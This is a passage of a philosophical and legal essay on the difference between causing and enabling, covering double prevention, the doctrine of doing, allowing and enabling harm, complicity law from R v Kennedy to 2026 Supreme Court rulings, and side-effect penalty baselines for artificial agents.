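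Unlike the other accounts, this model does not let the laboratory's habits affect whether oxygen counts as a cause or an enabling condition. Oxygen combines with fuel in the same way whether or not anyone expected it to be there, so if it enables the fire in the barn, it should also enable the fire in the laboratory. Someone who wants the distinction to be based on the facts might count that in the model's favour. But it is hard to say what force the match or the oxygen exerts, or what the hay was tending to do beforehand. If we extend "tendency" to chemistry, we are no longer measuring forces.

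The gate suits the model better. The water pushes the gate towards opening and the wedge holds it back. Ana pulls only on the wedge, so she exerts no force on the gate. It is natural to say that she let the gate open, and an account based on forces can explain why without mentioning rules or expectations. On that account, case C is enabling, as Foot held, while on the account based on possibilities it is causing.

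### Dependence and production

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that "cause" covers two relations that usually occur together. An outcome depends on an event if the outcome would not have happened without the event. An event produces an outcome if it brings the outcome about through a connected process. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw produces the breakage, but the breakage doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

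One event can also depend on another that did not produce it. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her. He shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down, and she bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, yet no process runs from his guns to the target. Philosophers call this double prevention, which means preventing something that would have prevented the outcome.

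Case C is double prevention. The wedge would have kept the gate shut, and Ana stopped it from doing so. Let A be 1 if she pulls, W be 1 if the wedge is in place, P be 1 if the water is pressing, and F now be 1 if the field floods. Then

W = 1 − A  
F = P × (1 − W)

and substituting the first line into the second gives F = P × A. With values of 0 and 1, multiplying is the same as taking the smaller number, so this is the equation for the match and the oxygen again. Mill's symmetry returns as soon as we leave the wedge out. With the wedge included, we can say that the flood depends on both Ana and the water but that only the water produces it.

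This suggests a simple answer, that performing is producing an outcome and enabling is doing something that the outcome depends on but that does not produce it. Production and dependence do not vary with anyone's norms, although people who apply these concepts still have to choose which outcome to ask about.

Many ordinary causes work by double prevention. Jonathan Schaffer's best-known example is a gun. In many guns, a spring presses on the hammer or firing pin while a catch holds it back, and pulling the trigger only moves the catch out of the way. This is case C with a spring instead of the water. If producing is required for performing, a person who fires such a gun only enables the shot, while someone whose trigger drives the firing pin directly performs it. Yet we would say that both people fired their guns, without checking the mechanism. Schaffer argues that muscles work similarly,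 since the signal to contract leads to the removal of a chemical block. If he is right, even Suzy's throw began with the removal of a barrier.

Turning the key, our standard example of performing, has the same structure as pulling out the wedge. When Ana turns the key on Friday, she draws back a bolt, and the water pushes the gate open.

A defender of Hall could accept that the shooter doesn't produce the death and add that dependence is enough for blame. Whether removing a barrier is morally different from pushing is a further question. Or the defender could treat the whole gun as one device, so that pulling the trigger produces the shot and the catch is an internal detail. But we could just as well treat the wedge and the gate as one device, and then Ana produces the flood. The distinction between dependence and production is, I think, real, but it differs from the one between enabling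 and performing.

### Making an action exist at all

Every account so far takes the variables as given and describes how one affects another. A different proposal is that causing changes the value of a variable, while enabling makes the variable exist.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that nobody can model evolution the way physicists normally model a system. A physicist starts with a phase space, a list of the quantities that describe a system and the values they can take, and then writes equations for how those quantities change. In evolution, they argue, the set of relevant quantities keeps changing, and we can identify them only afterwards. Kauffman often uses the example of the swim bladder, which helps a fish control its depth. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live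 in one, but before then no such way of life existed to be assigned a probability. Longo and his co-authors conclude that if a cause is something whose effect follows from a law, we can't assign causes to this long-run history, and "enablement", or making possible, has to take their place.

The preprint *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) applies a similar distinction to agents. Enabling makes an agent and its actions exist in a stable form, and causation is the difference those actions make once they exist. In the paper's small simulated world, an agent moves around a ring, suffers damage and uses a budget to repair itself. One measure counts the states from which the agent can keep itself going. Another, called empowerment, measures in bits how much the agent's choice of moves can affect where it ends up. In the full version, the count is 64 and the median empowerment is 1.66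 bits. When the effect of a move no longer depends on when the agent makes it, the count stays at 64 but median empowerment falls to 1.12 bits. Without repair, both figures are zero.

The middle result is the most informative because the agent's influence changes while the number of states that sustain it does not. The last result is less informative than it looks because Tsiokos sets empowerment to zero by convention when no such states remain. Tsiokos also takes the agent's actions as given and does not try to discover them.

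On this proposal, oxygen is a cause of the fire and doesn't enable it. There was already a fact about whether the barn was burning, and the oxygen helped to change it, as the match did. Both are therefore causes, in the laboratory as much as in the barn. Pulling out the wedge is likewise a cause of the flood. Handing Ben the key is different, because it gives him an action he didn't have. Tsiokos counts a command as an action only if the agent can afford it, and we could similarly say that turning a key isn't an action for Ben until he has one. An action in this sense is close to what we have been calling an option, and whether Ben has it doesn't depend on how likely he is to use the key.

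What counts as an agent's action depends on how the modeller lists the variables. Tsiokos gives an example in which a clock alone determines the outcome. If the modeller lists the clock's setting as the agent's action, the agent appears to have 1 bit of control. If the modeller lists it as part of the surroundings, the agent has none. The second list is the right one, because the agent can't set the clock. The choice is less clear in the case of the gate. One modeller could say that Ana's key gives Ben a new action. Another could include the variable "Ben has a key that fits" from the start, so that the handover changes its value from 0 on Sunday to 1 on Monday. Both models give the same chance of a flood if Ben tries to open the gate, and they also match if he doesn't.

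## Removing an obstacle to harm

Suppose a man is asleep in the field when Ana pulls out the wedge. She knows he is there, and the flood drowns him. The accounts of causation above disagree about whether she caused the flood or let it happen, and the answer now matters morally. Many moral philosophers accept the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Most of us think that a person may not break a stranger's arm to save her own, but that she may let his arm break if she can save only one. So if Ana took the wedge because she needed it to save her own life, whether she was justified may depend on whether she did harm or allowed it.

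### Three carts on a hill

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland give the standard examples, which go back to Bennett, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014). John does harm if he pushes a cart standing at the top of a hill and it rolls down and injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom. He allows harm if the cart is already rolling and he could put a rock in its way but doesn't. He enables harm if the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it and he takes the rock away.

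In *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, Rickless (2011) defines enabling harm as withdrawing an obstacle that would otherwise have prevented a causal sequence already under way from leading to foreseen harm. This is narrower than the sense of "enabling" we have been using, because the agent must foresee the harm and the harm must come from something already happening before she acted. Cutting a key for oneself therefore does not qualify, nor does arming someone who has not yet decided to hurt anyone.

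Philosophers agree about the first two carts but not about the removed rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing, which Charlotte Franziska Unruh has maintained since 2025, sorts their answers into four groups. Bennett and Warren Quinn hold that people who remove barriers do harm, because the harm comes about through something they do. Foot and Rickless hold that they allow it. Jeff McMahan and Fiona Woollard hold that it depends on the barrier. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Barry and Øverland put removals in a category of their own. (Woollard herself revised the entry between 2016 and 2024.)

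How to classify the act is a separate question from how much it takes to justify it. Hanser thinks that preventing someone from being saved is neither doing harm nor allowing it, yet he agrees with Foot and Rickless that, other things being equal, it is morally equivalent to allowing harm. Rickless calls this claim the Equivalence Hypothesis and defends it. McMahan, Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow reject it and hold that many cases of enabling harm are morally no different from doing harm. Barry and Øverland also reject it, but they place enabling harm between allowing it and doing it. On their view, people must make greater sacrifices to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still greater sacrifices to avoid doing it.

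Foot's reason concerns rights. A negative right is a right against interference, a positive right is a right to help, and violating a negative right usually takes more to justify. Interfering, as Foot understands it, means breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one. Ana starts nothing new when she pulls out the wedge, so on this view the sleeping man could complain only that she denied him protection. That is hard to accept, because he needs her to leave the wedge alone rather than to help him, and that sounds like something a right against interference would cover.

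### Rickless's argument

Rickless says there is every reason to accept the Equivalence Hypothesis and no reason to reject it. As the Stanford entry reports it, his defence mostly deals with awkward cases.

1. Some people who remove a barrier clearly seem only to allow harm. A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it. She disconnects him to save the five, and he dies.
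2. Other removals seem more like killing. Someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up, and his enemy whisks it away. Here, Rickless argues, the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. If a firefighter moves the net to catch five other people, he merely allows the one to die, and the same is true of a passer-by who moves it for that reason.
3. Some removals seem like killing even without malice. An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and somebody pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. But no threatening sequence was under way before the lever moved, so this person initiates a harmful sequence and does not count as enabling harm.
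4. Once we set these cases aside, no case of enabling is left that gives us a reason to think it worse than allowing.

The appeal to malice is the least convincing step, because Rickless removes the malice and also adds five people to save. Many philosophers think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, even though the bystander then kills the one. If saving five can justify killing in that case, then a passer-by may be permitted to move the net to save five even if he doesn't merely allow a death. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) similarly objects that some of the cases philosophers offer for equivalence are too much like the trolley case to be very informative. A fairer test would keep the numbers even and compare two passers-by. One has no grudge against anyone and takes the net because he has always wanted one. The other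 already has a net and won't fetch it. The first seems worse, and malice can't explain why.

The same article argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people act on the reasonable belief that an obstacle will stay where it is. This seems right about the sleeping man, who lay down in the field because the gate was shut. Opening the gate takes away a protection he was relying on, whereas failing to rescue him from a flood does not.

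Rickless's reply about the gallows raises a different problem for case C. Gravity pulls on the condemned man the whole time the trapdoor holds him up, just as water presses on the gate the whole time the wedge holds it shut. If nothing threatening was under way on the gallows, then perhaps nothing threatening was under way in the channel either, and Ana initiated the flood when she pulled out the wedge. To get a clear case of enabling by Rickless's definition, we could make case C like the case of the removed rock, with water in place of the cart. The channel is empty, and a surge of water is coming down from the hills. Ana pulls out the wedge and opens the gate a few minutes before the surge arrives.

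The difference between standing water and a surge is hard to specify. A force acts in both, so that can't be the difference. It might be whether something is already moving towards the victim, but the answer can depend on where we begin the story. Two people can agree about where the water was at every moment and still disagree about when the flood began. One traces it back to the rain in the hills and says it had been on its way for days and had got as far as the gate, while the other starts with the still water in the channel and says there was no flood until Ana touched the wedge.

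### A category in between

Barry and Øverland replace the search for a pre-existing sequence with two conditions, which Woollard (2019) sets out in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. The first is a relevant action, which exists if an explanation of how the agent was relevant to the harm refers to something she did. The second is a complete causal process, which exists if an intact sequence links that action to the harm. A person who does harm meets both conditions, a person who allows harm meets neither, and a person who enables harm meets only the first. When John removes the rock and throws it aside, a process may run from him to a tree that the rock hits, but none runs from him through the cart to Tom.

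Barry and Øverland also discuss a cart held at the top of a hill by a rock. Someone removes the rock, and the cart rolls down and injures a person below. She gives the cart no energy, but Barry and Øverland say that a complete causal process links her to the injury because she releases energy the cart had stored, so she does harm. This is the closest match in the literature to case C, where Ana releases the water's stored energy. By their reasoning, Ana does harm if the water is standing behind the gate, and enables harm if the surge is still on its way. Barry and Øverland seem to agree more or less with Rickless about which acts are enabling, but disagree about how serious enabling is.

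Woollard asks what passing on energy and releasing it have in common that lets each complete a causal process. She also doubts that energy is the right thing to look for. We naturally speak of an intact sequence from act to result when a registrar pronounces a couple married or someone gives money through an online bank, though nobody would explain that sequence by momentum. Barry and Øverland say they do not mean to cover such cases, but their book is about whether rich countries contribute to global poverty, partly through trade agreements, which do not work by momentum either.

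The other condition also leaves something unexplained. Barry and Øverland adapted it from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought that we can ask how an agent did harm but not how she allowed it. Woollard offers a counterexample. When she is late to collect their children, her husband wants to know how it happened, and the answer may be that she was playing with a puppy. Playing with a puppy is an action, yet she merely failed to turn up. Barry and Øverland avoid this problem by asking how the agent was relevant to the outcome, and the answer is then that she did not collect the children. But they don't explain how to identify the relevant fact about what she did that afternoon.

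Their moral argument for a middle category starts from what they call giving rise to cost. A person gives rise to cost when their location, movements or agency result in somebody suffering harm, and that person may have to bear greater costs to prevent the harm. Unless the harm would have happened anyway, doers and enablers both give rise to cost, while mere allowers do not. Doers have more control over whether they give rise to cost, because enablers depend on a process that someone or something else began. That may be true as a rule, but it isn't true of Ana, who can see the surge coming and the man lying in its path.

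Woollard also reacts to some of the cases differently from Barry and Øverland. Suppose a runaway cart is about to crush your arm or leg, and you can protect yourself only by taking a rock that is blocking the way of another cart. If you take it, the other cart will kill someone. Barry and Øverland find it "plainly impermissible" to take the rock, but Woollard doesn't. An argument that relies on such reactions will persuade only those who share them.

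### Whose barrier it is

McMahan thinks that whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm or merely allowing it depends on three facts: whether the person removing the barrier also provided it, whether it is self-sustaining or requires more from that person, and whether it is already operative. Removing it counts as merely allowing harm if that person provided it and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. Otherwise it counts as doing harm. His cases concern killing and letting die, so we can apply his rule to the man in the field, who will drown.

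| What Ana does | Who provided the barrier | Does it last without her? | Is it holding water back? | McMahan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops holding the gate shut with her shoulder | Ana | No | Yes | She allows the death |
| Pulls out a wedge she hammered in last year | Ana | Yes | Yes | She kills him |
| Pulls out her wedge before the surge arrives | Ana | Yes | Not yet | She allows the death |
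| Pulls out a farmhand's wedge | The farmhand | Yes | Either | She kills him |

The rule handles the earlier examples well. The enemy did not provide the net, so he kills the man who jumped. The doctor provided the respirator and has to keep it running, so she lets her patient die. McMahan also allows one person to act for another, so a second firefighter can move the first one's net without becoming a killer. In another of his cases, a woman's accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of her income to save the lives of people in a poor village, and she telephones to stop him. It would be odd to say that she kills the villagers, and on McMahan's rule she doesn't, because the money is hers and has not yet been sent.

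The rule makes some sense. Frances Kamm observes that someone we let die loses only life that he would have had through our help. The man in the field depends on Ana's help in this way while her shoulder is against the gate. Once she has hammered in a wedge and gone home, he no longer depends on her efforts, so if she later removes the wedge, it is more natural to say that she takes something from him.

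Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, point out that for McMahan, aid that needs no further action can still fail to be self-sustaining if it uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider". A life-support machine may run by itself, but if it draws on the provider's resources, switching it off is letting die. Persson and Savulescu object that whether something properly belongs to a person is a moral question, and they suspect that McMahan classifies these withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. In the second row of the table, the wedge may not count as self-sustaining aid if it is Ana's property and she needs it to repair her own roof, in which case she only allows the man to drown. The Stanford entry notes the same difficulty with the gallows, where someone who owns the trapdoor might count as merely letting the prisoner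 die.

Persson and Savulescu would classify the cases by asking whether the death would have occurred if the agent had made no decision, for instance because she was unconscious. Had Ana been unconscious, the wedge would have stayed in, so she causes the death whoever owns the wedge. This test has uncomfortable results in medicine. In 1993 the Law Lords authorised doctors to remove the feeding tube from Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state, and treated this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu say that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty bag of nutrition would have been letting him die. This does not trouble them, because they think the distinction between causing death and letting die has no moral significance. Anyone who thinks it does must explain why it should matter so much whether the tube is still in place.

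Woollard, by contrast, makes ownership part of the account. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot get off the slope, and a parked car will stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard holds that Bob did harm if the car was Victor's, but enabled harm if it was Bob's own. She counts enabling harm as a way of allowing it, though one that is harder to justify than standing by. To test the moral difference, she supposes that a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once. She thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

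Her explanation is that the absence of a barrier is usually not a substantial enough fact to be part of a sequence leading to harm. It becomes substantial when the barrier belongs to the victim and he is using it, because the default is that other people leave our property alone. Her main criticism of Barry and Øverland is that they assume that whoever removes a barrier enables harm, and that these are the same cases over which people's judgements waver. If Bob does harm by driving off in Victor's car, some people who remove barriers are not enablers, and we cannot tell which ones from facts about energy.

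Woollard is surely right that Bob has less excuse for taking Victor's car. It is less clear that ownership should affect whether he does harm. The boulder rolls down the same slope in both versions, and if Bob and Victor were in court over who owned the car, we couldn't say whether Bob had done harm until the court ruled. Persson and Savulescu's charge of circularity is a little too strong here, since ownership doesn't settle permissibility. Someone who pulls a rope away from a climber may act terribly even if he owns the rope. But if the classification depends on ownership, people can agree about what happened and still disagree about whether Bob did harm. Hanser's approach seems better to me in this respect because it keeps ownership out of the classification. He classifies both versions as preventing someone from being saved, and then says that this is worse than allowing harm when the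 resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. Hall also keeps such cases in one category, "denials of resources", and says that their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource.

In the abstract of *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan suggests that once we see where the distinction's appeal comes from, the intuitions it supports may seem "not so well grounded as one could wish".

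### What people say about the carts

Barry and colleagues ran three studies with people who were not philosophers. For each study, they recruited 240 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nobody took part in more than one study. Each participant read a single case, so thirty people read each version.

They added a fourth case to the three cart cases. A cart starts rolling by accident, and Tom will be safe if he can get out of its way. John puts a rock on the ground, the rock blocks Tom's escape, and the cart hits him. Every case came in two versions. In the culpable version, John knows that Tom is at risk and could act otherwise with little sacrifice. In the innocent version, he doesn't know about the danger and nobody could expect him to. One group classified each case as "doing harm" or "allowing harm", a second could also choose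 "enabling harm", and the third rated the statement "John should compensate Tom for the injury" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (fully agree).

| Case | Allowing (two choices) | Doing (three choices) | Allowing (three choices) | Enabling (three choices) | Compensation (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes cart, culpable | 17% | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes cart, innocent | 43% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.87 |
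| Doesn't stop cart, culpable | 90% | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Doesn't stop cart, innocent | 93% | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, culpable | 40% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, innocent | 60% | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Removes rock, culpable | 37% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes rock, innocent | 80% | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.50 |

When people had only two labels to choose from, they disagreed about the removed rock. After controlling for culpability, Barry and colleagues found that the odds of choosing "allowing" for removing the rock were 3.66 times the odds for pushing the cart and about a ninth of the odds for failing to stop the cart. Answers about blocking Tom's escape also fell in between. When people could also choose "enabling", it was the most common answer for both kinds of case, and Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should use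 three categories.

The figures don't fit that conclusion neatly. When John knowingly removes the rock, eleven people said he enabled harm, ten said he did it and nine said he allowed it, which is about what random answers would produce. Sixteen of the thirty who read about John innocently pushing the cart called that enabling, though it is supposed to be the plainest example of doing harm. Barry and Øverland later wrote that Sue, who replaces John in their book, does harm by pushing the cart whether or not she could have foreseen the result. They added that they knew of nobody who would disagree, although their own participants had. Perhaps some participants took "enabling harm" to mean contributing to it unintentionally, in which case we can learn little about barriers from their answers.

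The effect of culpability fits Rickless's suspicion that we mistake enabling for doing when we disapprove of the agent. When John was innocent, 80 per cent said that removing the rock was allowing harm, but only 37 per cent said so when he was culpable. Culpability made almost no difference when John failed to stop the cart, which might suggest that removing the rock is not simply another way of allowing harm. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and over 90 per cent already chose "allowing" in the cart case, which left little room for that share to rise.

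The compensation ratings are more revealing. When John was culpable, participants wanted him to pay about as much for removing the rock or blocking Tom's escape as for pushing the cart, and significantly more than for failing to stop it. When he was innocent, they rated removing the rock and blocking the escape like failing to stop the cart, and only pushing it was rated above the midpoint of 4. Innocence lowered the rating by 1.3 points for pushing the cart and 1.6 for failing to stop it, but by about 3.4 for removing the rock or blocking the escape.

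This result fits Barry and Øverland's two conditions fairly well. If John is to blame, the deciding factor seems to be whether he acted, and if he isn't, it seems to be whether his action started the harmful process. Someone who removes a barrier acts but doesn't start the process, so he is grouped with those who do harm if he is to blame and with those who allow it if he isn't. The result is weaker evidence about the Equivalence Hypothesis, which concerns how hard an act is to justify beforehand, because the participants were asked about payment afterwards. In the innocent versions, John doesn't even enable harm by Rickless's definition, because he foresees nothing.

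The participants' labels do not depend on the course of events alone. The cart, the rock and John's movements are the same in both versions, but people classified the versions differently depending on what John knew. The Stanford entry cites other experiments with similar results, including one on end-of-life decisions. The line could still be principled, since people might be applying a factual distinction and letting blame interfere with it. Bennett listed this among the possibilities, and the answers about innocently pushing the cart could be an example of it, or of the opposite. Camilla Colombo, whom the entry also discusses, suggests that the distinction works as a rule of thumb for identifying people who are especially responsible for harm, and that it becomes less reliable when a case is unusual or its description is incomplete.

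Barry and colleagues did not tell participants who owned the rock or who had put it there. If John did not put it there, McMahan's rule counts his removing it as doing harm, but only 13 to 33 per cent of participants said this when they had three choices. Woollard wants to know whether people also disagree about Bob driving off in Victor's car. An experiment that changed only the owner of the car could show whether ownership affects what people think Bob did, or only what they think he owes.

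## Enabling another agent's choice

In case B, Ana cuts a key and hands it to Ben. Suppose that on Friday he opens the gate and floods the field. He could not have done so without Ana's key, but if asked who flooded the field, nearly everyone will name Ben. Many will add that Ana should be held responsible too. In law, the first reply rests on a rule about causation and the second on a rule about complicity.

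### When a free act breaks the chain

Hart and Honoré held that people tracing a harm back through its causes usually stop when they reach a deliberate human act. Suppose someone knows a hurricane is coming and weakens the bracing of his neighbour's roof. If the wind then brings the roof down, people will say that he caused the collapse. They trace the damage back past the wind because the wind makes no choices. The same reasoning applies to case C, with water in place of wind. In case B, anyone who traces the flood back reaches Ben before Ana. If his act was free, informed and deliberate, it breaks the causal chain, and her handover becomes one of the circumstances in which he acted.

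PastPaperHero, a website of study notes for law students, gives the English case of R v Kennedy (2007) as an example. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin, and another man injected himself with it and died. The House of Lords held that the victim's own choice broke the causal link between Kennedy's act and the death.

The principle has exceptions. If Ana holds a gun to Ben's head, he does not act freely, and she causes the flood. She also causes it if she deceives him, for instance by telling him that the channel is dry and asking him to test the lock, or if he is six years old and does not know what the gate is for. Finally, she may have a duty to guard against what he does. In the English case of Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable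 because he should have secured the house against thieves.

Duress, deception and incapacity seem to be facts about Ben and his situation. But a duty to guard the key depends on what Ana owes the farmer, so two people who agree about everything that happened can disagree about whether Ben's act broke the chain of causation. A choice can also be more or less free. In R v Wallace (2018), also covered by PastPaperHero, the victim suffered catastrophic injuries and then chose euthanasia. The court asked whether the injuries were still an operating and significant cause of his death, and did not treat his choice as automatically breaking the chain.

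Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experiments in psychology support both of Hart and Honoré's main principles, about abnormal events and about choice, as descriptions of how people select causes. Feinberg doubted that voluntary acts are as special as the principle about choice makes them. He thought that the more we can expect a person's act, the less it breaks the causal chain, whether or not the act is voluntary. On his view, Ben breaks the chain if he is 2 per cent likely to use the key, but may not if he is 90 per cent likely to. That makes the actual effect of Ana's act the test. Oddly, whether Ben breaks the chain then depends on how well someone could have predicted his act, even though he deliberates in the same way in both cases.

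### Why the helper is still liable

Even if Ben's choice breaks the causal chain, criminal law may still hold Ana liable. The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish explained why in 1985. The law treats a free choice as something that other people do not cause, so it cannot hold a helper liable for causing the crime. It relies instead on complicity, in which the helper's liability derives from the crime of the person she helps, who is called the principal.

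Kadish's account explains why the two doctrines fit together. If Ben knows what he is doing, he is the principal and Ana is his accomplice. If she tricks him into opening the gate, he commits no crime for her to be an accomplice to, but his act doesn't break the chain of causation, so she is the principal. A helper can also be liable under neither doctrine. In Kennedy's case, the man who died had injected himself. He had not committed manslaughter, so Kennedy could not be an accomplice to it, and because he had chosen to inject himself, Kennedy had not caused his death. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter.

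The labels "principal" and "accomplice" do not indicate who is more to blame. If a gang leader pays a subordinate to kill somebody, the subordinate is the principal and the leader is an accomplice, even if the leader is more blameworthy.

A person can be complicit in a crime that would have happened without their help. In an 1894 Alabama Supreme Court case, a judge named Tally learned that several men were chasing a man named Ross to kill him, and that a relative had telegraphed a warning. Tally sent his own telegram to stop the operator from delivering it, and the men killed Ross. The court held that it did not matter whether Ross would have died anyway, as long as Tally had made the killing easier. Kadish took cases like this to show that help counts if it could have contributed to the principal's act, even if nobody can prove that it made a difference.

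So a person can be complicit without having either kind of effect. Suppose Ben already owns a key and uses Ana's only because it turns more smoothly. Giving him her key didn't change what he could achieve or the chance of a flood, so its enabling effect and actual effect are both zero. She can still be his accomplice if she meant to help him flood the field.

### Help that anyone could have had

Locksmiths cut keys for strangers and know that a few of these customers are thieves. American courts have recently had to decide, mostly in suits for damages, how far such knowledge makes a business responsible for what its customers do.

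In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist organisation ISIS. The family of one of them, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) sets out the test, which comes from an earlier case, Halberstam v. Welch. In that case a burglar killed a man, and an appeals court held the burglar's partner liable because she had kept the books for his burglary business for years. The test has three elements:

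1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a part in an illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself.

To decide whether help was substantial, courts consider the nature of the wrong, the amount of help and how long it lasted, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind. They weigh knowledge and assistance together, so the less a defendant knew, the more help is required, and vice versa. Under a related rule that Courthouse News quotes from the opinion, the weaker the link between the help and the wrong, the more a court should demand intentional aid.

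The Supreme Court unanimously found that the family had satisfied the first two elements but not the third. Anyone could use the platforms, and the recommendation algorithms matched any content to users who were likely to want it. The family did not claim that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack or that the companies had given it special treatment. It mainly complained that the companies had failed to remove ISIS, and the Court found no duty to do so. The Court also criticised the appeals court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS, which is close to what this report calls an enabling effect, instead of asking whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with ISIS's actions.

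Two years later, in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico, the Court applied similar reasoning to guns. According to CBS News, Mexico argued that gun manufacturers knowingly aided unlawful sales to straw purchasers, who buy guns for someone else, and that the guns then reached drug cartels across the border. A federal statute bars most suits against gun manufacturers over crimes that other people commit with their products, but it makes an exception for a manufacturer that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing firearms. Aiding someone else's violation can qualify. The Congressional Research Service reports that an appeals court let the suit proceed after finding that Mexico had sufficiently alleged aiding and abetting and that the companies' conduct was a proximate cause of its injuries.

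The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision without needing to settle causation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion that a manufacturer is not the accomplice of every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law". *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's observation, in a separate opinion, that Mexico had not identified the dealers who would be the principals. Under Kadish's account this gap is serious, because an accomplice's liability has to derive from somebody's wrong, and Mexico described a long series of choices by dealers, buyers and traffickers without identifying a particular person in Ben's position.

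A supplier can still be guilty of conspiracy. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold morphine to a small-town doctor in enormous quantities, with discounts for large orders. Those sales were closer to cutting Ben a key after he has explained what he wants it for.

The Court narrowed liability for helpers again in 2026. In March it ruled for Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its customers' illegal copying of music. A monitoring company had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices of infringement, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended the infringement, which a copyright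 owner can show only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. In June the Court ruled similarly on patents, holding that inducing infringement requires active steps and that omissions are not enough, as Lerner David's *Supreme Court Clarifies Induced Infringement Standard and Reinforces Skinny-Label Protection* reports.

Later in June, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system for the Chinese government to identify them, and that officials had used it to find and torture them. If that is true, Cisco's help was very closely tailored. The plaintiffs lost because the majority held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law, and that the statute on torture does not cover people who aid and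 abet it. The statute applies to anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The majority read this as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim, whereas helpers may be one or more steps removed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from both holdings. The ruling concerns the right to sue, so it does not show that Cisco's alleged help was innocent.

The cases on platforms, guns and copyright come close to a factual test of whether the help was tailored to the wrongdoing or was the same help everyone got. But intention and duty also matter, and according to the summary of the Taamneh decision, aiding and abetting does not lend itself to "crisp, bright-line distinctions".

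### Charging a machine for what people do

People who design artificial agents encounter case B when they try to penalise a machine for its side effects. If a person reacts to what the machine does and breaks something, somebody has to decide whether the breakage goes on the machine's account. Alex Turner, a researcher who has worked on such penalties, tried in 2018 to settle this with a formula. He began with five ways in which an agent might start a small forest fire in California:

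1. It lights the fire in plain view.
2. It deliberately persuades someone to light it.
3. It incites someone without meaning to, though perhaps predictably.
4. It sets off a moderately complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light it.
5. It sets off a butterfly effect, a tiny disturbance that grows until there is a fire.

Turner doubted that responsibility differs much between these cases. In each, there is a fire if the agent acts and no fire if it doesn't. He suspected that we regard some effects as beyond our control only because we are unsure what our actions will lead to. If we knew everything and still chose the action that led to the fire, we could blame only ourselves.

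Uncertainty may explain the butterfly case, but not the persuasion case. Even an agent that knows it will persuade someone leaves that person to decide. For this reason, Hart and Honoré would say that the causal chain breaks after the first case, whereas Turner treats the person who lights the fire as no different from the wind.

His formula uses a human and a machine who take turns. Write E(h, m) for everything that happens if the human behaves in way h and the machine carries out plan m. The inaction baseline charges the machine with

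E(h, m) − E(h, nothing)

or every effect that would not have occurred if the machine had stayed idle throughout. For step t, the stepwise baseline compares the plan stopped after t steps with the plan stopped after t − 1 steps.

In Turner's test case, a human can break a vase only if the machine has first pushed it within reach. The machine pushes the vase at step 1, and the human breaks it at step 2.

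| | What happens | If the machine had been idle throughout | If the machine had been idle from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The machine pushes the vase within reach | The vase stays out of reach | The vase stays out of reach |
| Step 2 | The human breaks the vase | The vase is intact | The vase is already within reach, and the human breaks it |
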